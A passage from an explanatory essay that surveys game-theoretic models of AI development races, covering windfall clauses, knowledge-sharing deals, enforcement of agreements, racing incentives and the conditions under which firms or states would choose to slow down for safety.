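Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, companies would commit in advance to donate a large part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI to good causes. The donations wouldn't compensate a particular rival, but they would reduce the winner's advantage, so companies would have less reason to cut corners to win.

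*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack) adds the clause to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm in the model has a capability and chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing. "Enmity" measures how much a firm minds a rival winning, from 0, if the rival's win is as good as its own, to 1, if it is as bad as a disaster. The paper defines a similar measure for donations, from 0, if a firm values the donated money as much as its own profits, to 1, if it finds the donation as bad as a disaster.

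Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 above its nearest rival's and enmity is 0.5. If both firms know this, the leader takes only enough care for a 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, because more would let the rival overtake it. With winning worth 1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.2. Now suppose both firms sign a clause that requires the winner to donate 68 per cent of its prize, and their dislike of donating is 0.3. The rival then has less to gain from overtaking, so the leader can take full precautions without being overtaken. The leader's expected payoff doubles to about 0.8 and the rival's rises to about 0.64, so the leader gains from signing even though it knew from the start that it was ahead.

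Bova and colleagues also compare firms that sign early, before they know their capabilities, with firms that sign late. In their standard two-firm case, an early clause guarantees full safety only if the winner must donate everything, and firms gain from such a clause only if their dislike of donating is about 0.4 or lower. Firms that know their capabilities can choose a pledge just large enough for the actual gap between them. If the race isn't already safe, some clause then benefits them whenever their dislike of donating is 0.5 or lower. Knowing who leads can therefore make agreement easier, contrary to the first answer. Firms are also more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous.

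The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no firm would bind itself alone. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but their standard case gives reason for doubt. They draw the two firms' capabilities at random between 0 and 2 and set enmity at 0.5. About 56 per cent of the time, the leader is then at least 0.5 ahead, a large enough lead for it to take full precautions without any clause. Such a leader would lose by donating unless it valued the donations as much as its own profits. If it withdrew, the race in the model would be no more dangerous, but the good causes would lose their money. A winner might also become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to make it pay.

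### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Side payments can also go from the leader to a laggard, depending on which of them would rather race. In the four-developer example, the constraint reduces the leader's prize, so the followers pay the leader. A different constraint might require the laggard to give up its chance of overtaking, and then the leader would have to pay.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models that kind of deal between two states. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Enough discoveries lead to transformative AI, which brings lasting benefits to the state that reaches it first and lasting harm to the other. Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take.

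Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard uses technology the leader has already tested. If either breaks the deal, both go back to the strategies they would have followed without it, which usually means a race.

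The size of the gap can decide whether the two states agree. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, they make a deal only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. A leader three or more discoveries ahead also prefers to race, because the laggard is no longer enough of a threat to be worth making concessions to. In other examples, a wider range of gaps leads to a deal. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If those advances are valuable enough, the states don't make a deal at any gap.

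Paying a laggard to stop research can fail in cases where sharing knowledge with it would work. A leader that pays cash keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is too far behind to make racing worthwhile, and then the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing just before the payments would stop, which gives the leader reason to stop paying sooner. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the deal can collapse before it starts. A single large payment is no better, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, so the leader has a continuing reason to share. But Stafford and Trager also find cases where only cash works.

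A leader could instead let the laggard use its systems over the internet without revealing how they work. But the leader could cut off access at any time, and the laggard would have learned less that could help it rejoin the race.

Stafford and Trager discuss a real case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. States without such weapons objected to a permanent division between countries that had them and countries that did not, and the superpowers added commitments to share civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

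The treaty is weaker evidence for the model than those numbers suggest. Some states also had allies who promised to defend them with nuclear weapons, so technology wasn't their only reason to forgo their own. Stafford and Trager cite studies that found states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, although one also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. An AI leader would face a similar problem, because knowledge that improves civilian systems may also help a laggard catch up on dangerous ones.

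### Keeping the bargain

Side payments that give a party a reason to sign may not give it a reason to comply. If the followers pay the leader 13.5 in advance, it can go back to racing for an expected 83.5, which is more than the 80 it gets by complying. If they pay in instalments and stop when the leader races, an open breach leaves it with about 70, so it does better to comply. The leader may still be tempted to race in secret while it collects the payments.

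Hobbes raised the general problem through a character he called the Foole, who asks why anyone should keep an agreement when they would gain by breaking it. Gauthier answered by distinguishing two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the highest payoff. A constrained maximiser also cares only about its own payoff, but it keeps fair agreements with others who will keep them too, and protects itself against everyone else. *Two Gauthiers?*, by the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, summarises Gauthier's argument that an agent does best by becoming a constrained maximiser and that, once it has become one, it is rational to act as one.

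The argument depends on recognising the right partners. In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, two parties get 4 each if both pause and 3 each if both race, while a party that races alone gets 6 and the other gets 1. Suppose that half of all developers are constrained maximisers and that developers meet at random. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and then both pause. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for another constrained maximiser 10 per cent of the time, and then it pauses while the other races. In all other cases, both sides race. On average, constrained maximisers get 3.3 and straightforward maximisers get 3.15.

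If the error rate rises to 20 per cent, constrained maximisers average 3.2 and straightforward maximisers average 3.3. With these payoffs, constrained maximisers do better only if they recognise one another more than five times as often as they mistake a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one. If only one developer in ten is a constrained maximiser, the ratio has to be above 21.

In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), the economist Ken Binmore rejects the idea that people can reliably read one another's dispositions, which he calls the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He remarks that any newspaper is full of examples of successful deceit. A developer that could successfully pose as a constrained maximiser would do better than a sincere one, so every developer has a reason to learn to pose as one.

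Gauthier replies that his argument only requires people to be "translucent", not perfectly transparent. He means that others can read their dispositions more often than chance would allow. A company leaves evidence of its disposition in its past conduct, its contracts and the powers of its board. But owners can replace the board, and a long record of keeping small promises may be weak evidence of what a company would do when it could win the whole market by breaking a large one.

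For Binmore, an agreement holds only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better to keep it than to break it, given how the others would respond. Paul Seabright (2006), another economist, illustrates Binmore's view of ethics with disarmament, where no one is morally required to disarm alone and rely on exhortation to restrain the rest. As evidence, Binmore cites experiments in which slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. He also cites two surveys of experiments on contributing to a common fund, which found that about 90 per cent of participants ended up giving nothing. Rivals who cooperate at first may therefore stop once they learn that they gain by cheating.

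Another critic, the philosopher Michael Moehler, objects that Gauthier's constrained maximisation brings morality into what was meant to be a purely self-interested account of rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Jean Hampton had raised a related problem for Hobbes: if rational people can't cooperate before they sign a contract, the same reasoning should lead them to break it afterwards.

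Buchanan expected straightforward maximisers to keep a contract in some circumstances. In his example, either party would gain by cheating while the other complied (3 for one, 4 for the other), but each knows that the other would respond and return both of them to conflict. With only two parties, that threat is enough to make both comply. In a large group, one member's cheating barely affects what the others do, so the contract needs an outside enforcer. Two states or four leading developers are closer to the two-party case, provided that each can see what the others are doing.

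## Third answer: self-interest leads to racing

Buchanan's two parties keep their contract because each can retaliate if the other cheats. A race to a decisive technology may leave no time for retaliation, since the contest is over once one side wins. Pessimists conclude that selfish rivals will cut back on safety to finish first, even when they would all be better off going slowly.

### A race in which care costs speed

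*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this argument into a race model, which Bova and colleagues later extended with the Windfall Clause. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

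The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the laggard's expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard could instead overtake by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of almost s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety at which overtaking isn't worthwhile, which is s = Δ/e, or full precautions if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

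With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.3. If there is no gap between the teams, any enmity leads both to take no precautions, and disaster is certain.

Both teams would gain from a rule requiring full precautions. In the example with enmity of 0.6, the leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.4. But once the leader was taking full precautions, the laggard could cut its safety to just below 0.7, win, and get almost 0.7. Selfish teams would therefore sign the rule, but the laggard would break it unless something stopped it, so the model is a stronger argument against unenforced promises than against agreement itself.

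### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. With µ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
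|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Having more teams also raises it. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. The cut harms the team only if it would have won anyway, so the expected harm is the same amount divided by n. More rivals therefore reduce the expected harm from a cut without changing the benefit. The two balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), which is 0.4 in the last row of the table. When teams know everyone's capabilities, having more teams adds a further danger because the two best teams are likely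 to be closer in capability.

Information does harm because teams can use it to see when cutting corners on safety would help them. A team that knows nothing about where it or its rivals stand can't tell whether less safety would change the result. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a close rival has to hurry.

The last two patterns have exceptions. With µ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and two teams, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both know everything. With µ at 4 and private knowledge, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only weak teams take risks here, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

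The model also leaves out luck, since the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets a state with a lower score sometimes win. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time at m = 6 and 99 per cent at m = 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

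Luck also changes the effect of information. In one of their examples, with enmity of 0.9, the race is riskier when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, but only if m is above 6. Below that, the benefit of learning that a rival's capability is far from one's own outweighs the danger of learning that it is close. Rivals who think luck will matter a lot therefore have less to fear from disclosing their capabilities before they agree on limits.

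A wide gap doesn't always lower the risk, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use a technology before learning to reduce its risks. It finds that a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. Here the extra danger from a second racer makes both sides less careful, whereas in the opening section's harmony game it led both to pause. They take less care because total safety is an average of their precautions, and the loser's precautions mostly protect a prize that goes to the winner. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states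 that don't know their own capability may choose as little as 55 per cent of the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

Rivals may race even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

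In a made-up example, five firms are racing to build AGI and a sixth is deciding whether to join. The winner gets 100 if there is no disaster, but there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 400, whether or not it raced. Even a firm certain to win would expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, so all six would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if the sixth firm stays out, the others still race and it expects −120. If it joins, it has a one-in-six chance of winning, and it expects about −112.5 if its entry raises the risk to 31 per cent. It does better to join unless that would raise the risk by more than about 2.8 percentage points. Dziuda, in a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), explains that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

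*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that the region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. This makes sense if the catastrophe would hurt a follower as much as a leader. A worse catastrophe then lowers the payoffs from deploying and waiting equally, so firms make the same choice but expect a loss in more cases. The result depends on a firm's restraint doing little to protect it. In the example above, a firm whose entry added five percentage points to the risk would stay out.

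The number of firms also affects which policies help. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. In a crowded market, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are only a few developers. Mergers can help by reducing the number of competitors, and Dziuda suggests combining a limit on competitors with support for those that remain. A cautious public project can also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

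In the same model, selfish firms have a reason to ask for regulation. Each wants to slow down but fears that its rivals won't, so a rule that binds the whole industry can benefit them all. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from January 2026 that fits this account. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Neither statement committed the speaker's company to anything, so both are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

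A firm can also bind itself to going slowly, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that its competitors slow down as well if the commitment is convincing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that rivals slow only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

Gan models three companies progressing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get there in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to capability research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 per cent. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would cut the risk only to 53.6 per cent. Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the difference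 in risk between racing and the shared rule to competition for commercial leadership, and the rest to each company bearing only part of the danger it creates.

These figures assume how fast companies race, so they aren't evidence that companies race that fast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario, assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and then calculated how strongly the contest must reward speed for them to do so. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's share of the difference falls to 44 per cent.

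Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace without a speed limit if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, equally capable teams are the most dangerous, because each can still win by cutting corners. Sharing findings helps only if companies can no longer win that way, and Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

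### The argument from China

In policy debates, pessimists usually point to China. In October 2025, researchers and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, then argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", citing Alibaba's plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote him along with the 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the American government calls winning the race imperative, and a congressional commission that proposed an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

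The argument returned in September 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies endorsed slower development. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that critics, including the former Trump official David Sacks, replied that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to use regulation for their own benefit. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

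Amodei, whose essay had started the discussion, accepted part of the argument. He wrote that pacing in democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team can take more care the further ahead it is. On that reasoning, American companies can slow down alone, but Chinese competition limits how far. The American Enterprise Institute's warning is about a moratorium that China doesn't join, so it doesn't show that a mutual limit would be against American interests.

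The pessimists can answer that American companies may have almost no lead to give up. Roussel and colleagues model a race that carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They find that two states are most likely to both race when they are nearly level, even if both know the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

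Officials can also be wrong about how close a rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to study nuclear weapons, later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The American government also made the opposite mistake, underestimating Soviet progress on satellites until Sputnik reached orbit. Anyone making the argument from China therefore needs good evidence about Chinese capabilities, not just a fear of falling behind.

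### Whether rivals can respond

In most of these models, each side chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh point out that in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals cannot observe one another and respond. If a company could see a rival speed up, it might speed up too, and that prospect could keep both slow.

Abraham and colleagues study both kinds of game. Their single-choice version, described in the opening section, is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating against a cautious rival exceeds the shared harm, c. That gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the prize for reaching AGI first, B the prize for coming second, and x the chance that the cautious country still finishes first.

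Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. If both countries are cautious, each expects a payoff of 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 66, because its expected prize rises by 16 and it loses 10 by accelerating. If both accelerate, each expects only 50. Even so, both accelerate if they choose only once.

In the repeated version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. Ignoring any income before AGI arrives, a country that breaks the agreement gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it doesn't. Keeping the agreement is worth 60, so keeping it is better as long as the chance of AGI arriving in that round is below 62.5 per cent. Rivals with exactly the same payoffs can therefore avoid the prisoner's dilemma if they have time to respond.

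Pessimists reply that this time will run out. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI the same in every round, but it may rise as the technology improves. If both countries foresee a date when it will pass 62.5 per cent, they know that restraint will end then. In the round before, a country that waits gets 60 if AGI arrives and 50 if it doesn't, while one that accelerates gets 66 or 50, so both accelerate. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can prevent this, but only while neither side can identify the final rounds.

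Repetition also helps only if countries notice that a rival has accelerated, and a secret project might finish before anyone notices it. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's dynamic model, where firms respond to each other, they could again race forever if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped.

### How large the prize is

The racing models also assume that finishing first is worth much more than finishing second. Advocates of racing see the prize as a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the first state to build AGI would gain such an advantage.

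They argue that AI may improve gradually, in which case dominating a rival would require a lead of many steps instead of one. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which better software doesn't produce by itself. A lead may be hard to keep, because competitors can train their own systems on a leader's answers or steal the model. On a five-level security scale, where the top level can stop the best-resourced state attackers, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. And a state that expected to be dominated could sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres before the race was over.

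Going second may have advantages. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the benefits of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough second-mover advantage would change their model's result.

Pessimists reply that if AI systems can improve AI research, even a small lead could grow quickly before anyone steals or copies the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, though they note that the gains might shrink with each step. Governments could also race for an advantage that doesn't exist, because their choices depend on what they believe the winner will get. The threat of sabotage and bombing might deter a state from racing, but it could also lead states to race in secret or start a war.

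In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between rivals divided by their enmity. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers enmity, but copying and theft shrink the gap too. If they halve the gap from 0.3 to 0.15 and the enmity from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of disaster stays at 50 per cent. A smaller advantage makes the race safer only if enmity falls proportionally further than the gap, so close rivals could cut corners even when there is little to win. This is a serious problem for the case against racing, because the weak security that makes domination unlikely also keeps rivals close together.

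### What would count against this answer

The clearest evidence against the pessimists would be closely matched rivals making a real sacrifice to slow down, with no penalty for refusing, and staying slow while any of them could pull ahead. Sacks's challenge is a version of this test. If OpenAI and Anthropic cut the computing power they devote to capability research without a law requiring it, and neither used the other's restraint to take the lead, the racing models' predictions would have been wrong.

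Other kinds of restraint would be weaker evidence. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader that is far enough ahead will take full precautions, and Gan's predicts that companies will slow somewhat when a rival does. More audits without a change in speed would fit both models, and a slowdown caused by a chip shortage would not show whether a company was willing to hold back. For states, pessimists would find it hardest to explain a Chinese developer that knew it could overtake American companies during a slowdown and chose not to.

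## Fourth answer: shared danger makes restraint rational

A company that cares only about profit still has a reason to avoid a disaster that would end its profits. The racing models include this motive, but competition usually outweighs it. According to the fourth answer, the danger can be large enough that slowing down is in the company's own interest, even without a law or a contract.

### Two firms and a safety line

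Fudenberg and Koh make this argument about companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms develop AI at speeds from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which stands for research on controlling AI and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the level of safety. Above that level there is a yearly chance of disaster, called the hazard, which may rise as the gap grows. Pausing above that level doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up.

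A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both profits grow at α − β if both firms race. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategy profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the safety line and then move along it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides how far above the line to go before pausing.

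### How much danger is enough

Suppose two firms are level on the safety line. They discount future profits at 10 per cent a year (r = 0.10), α − β is 0.08, and safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5). Their profits grow by 8 per cent a year if both race and by 4 per cent if both pace. For each dollar of current annual profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04) = $16.67.

Racing under a constant hazard h is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.08 + h), because a yearly chance of losing everything reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is worth $20 if h is 0.03 and $14.29 if h is 0.05. The two options are worth the same if h is 0.04, so the firms do better by pacing together once the hazard exceeds about 4 per cent a year. If the hazard rises with distance from the line, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing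 worth the same.

A firm can't choose joint pacing on its own, so this comparison does not yet give a condition for equilibrium. If a firm slows down while an equal rival keeps racing, the rival's system remains just as dangerous and the slower firm only loses profit. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for behaviour that neither firm would want to change at any level of capability and safety. They find two cutoffs for the effective hazard.

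The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is again 0.04. Below it, a joint race is worth more to each firm than joint pacing, and a firm that races will earn at least as much as it would in a joint race, whatever its rival does, so neither firm would keep a promise to pace forever. Above the cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium because a firm that broke away would set off a race worth less to it than continued pacing.

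The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, which is 0.06 if α is 0.12 and β is 0.04. Up to that level, racing is still the best response to a rival that always races. Above it, a firm with a small lead does better by slowing to the safety line for a while, even though its rival is catching up, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

| Effective hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium |
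|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | $20.00 | $16.67 | Racing only |
| 5% a year | $14.29 | $16.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 7% a year | $11.11 | $16.67 | Pacing only |

The table covers only these two patterns, so "pacing only" doesn't rule out more complicated behaviour. The middle row resembles a stag hunt. It covers a range of hazards (1 − g)β wide, so the range grows with the harm that a rival's progress does to a firm. If α were 0.20 and β were 0.12, the range would run from 4 to 10 per cent. Two firms competing fiercely for the same customers could then keep racing at a hazard of 9 per cent a year, although each would earn nearly twice as much if both paced.

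A leader may be able to find out which kind of rival it faces without losing much profit. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing. If it paces until its rival catches up and then has to race, it earns 0.3396, which is 1.5 per cent less. If the rival also paces, the firm earns about 0.370 by their formulas. Pacing is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival has more than about a 17 per cent chance of joining in.

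### What makes pacing harder to sustain

Firms that are already far above the safety line may not wait for safety to catch up. In the example with a 5 per cent hazard, two evenly matched firms pause only if safety will catch up within about 1.8 years. If it will take longer, they keep racing, because pausing would mean they give up growth while still being exposed to the danger. At a hazard of 7 per cent, they would wait up to 4.3 years.

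Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs for a constant hazard would fall from 4 and 6 per cent to 2 and 3 per cent. But Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, if the hazard builds up slowly enough as the firms pull away from the line.

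Impatience favours racing when the danger grows over time. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 1 percentage point for each unit of capability above the line. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the effective hazard is about 5 per cent a year, so pacing can be sustained. At 20 per cent, the effective hazard falls to 2.9 per cent and only racing is an equilibrium. The danger is the same in both cases, but firms that badly need early revenue give less weight to the later years, when it is greatest.

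Fudenberg and Koh also let firms base their choices on each other's past conduct. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and both firms prefer pacing to a joint race, they can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. The analysis allows only threats that the firms would actually carry out.

Under some conditions, the probability of disaster by any given date also has an upper limit in every such equilibrium. A firm that pauses is partly protected because its rival also fears disaster, so it can count on a minimum payoff. Behaviour dangerous enough to push a firm's payoff below this minimum couldn't be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh derive the limit for firms that start level on the safety line, when safety moves at more than half of full speed and the discount rate is above α. The firms in the example above are too patient to meet the last condition.

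But cooperation between firms isn't necessarily safe. Fudenberg and Koh find cases where both firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by developing only as fast as safety allows.

### Hidden capabilities

So far, each firm has been able to see what its rival is building. In another version, each firm deploys a new system after a fixed lag, and its rival can't see the system until then. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead when the rival starts racing too. The table gives the longest lag at which joint pacing can still hold, using the earlier values for r, g and α − β.

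| Constant hazard above the line | Rival's progress does little harm (β = 0.04) | Rival's progress does more harm (β = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% a year | 10 months | 3 months |
| 5% a year | 10.8 years | 2.8 years |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify pacing. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because each firm prefers to stay on the safety line even without being threatened. But when capabilities are hidden, joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of danger. This result uses a weaker test of stability than the earlier ones. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal systems before release.

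### Two states considering a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask a similar question about states. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state suffers a loss of C in a catastrophe, whichever state caused it. The leader is ahead in capability by Δ, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

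A state that races adds 0.15 to its capability but has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win, so the model's "moratorium" is closer to very careful development than to a permanent ban.

The paper's appendix gives the values of C at which a state would rather pause. Let P be the state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, s the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and B = (1 − s)/σ.

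- Against a rival that pauses, it pauses if C is at least W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.
- Against a rival that races, it pauses if C is at least sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.2. If the states are equal, each pauses against a pausing rival if C is at least 0.76, and against a racing rival if C is at least 2.16. If one state is ahead by 0.2, it wins 73 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. The leader then pauses against a pausing rival at any C, and against a racing rival if C is at least 0.70. The laggard's thresholds are 1.57 against a pausing rival and 3.63 against a racing one.

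| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both pause, or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 2 | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

The equal states start in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, then move to Trust and then to Safe Harmony. The unequal states pass through Subversion instead of Trust.

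In the Subversion case, with C at 1, the laggard has a 27 per cent chance of winning if both sides pause and a 44 per cent chance if it races alone. When the laggard races, the leader still does better by pausing, with a payoff of 0.50 instead of 0.47, and this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 6.6 per cent. But the leader would get 0.73 if the laggard paused too. Racing raises the laggard's payoff by only about 0.04 and lowers the leader's by 0.23, so a side payment between those amounts would leave both better off if the laggard kept a promise to pause.

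A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a pause easier to reach. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the prize, the thresholds for equal states fall from 0.76 and 2.16 to 0.23 and 1.22. If the uncertainty, σ, is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86, because a small gain in capability then has a large effect on who wins.

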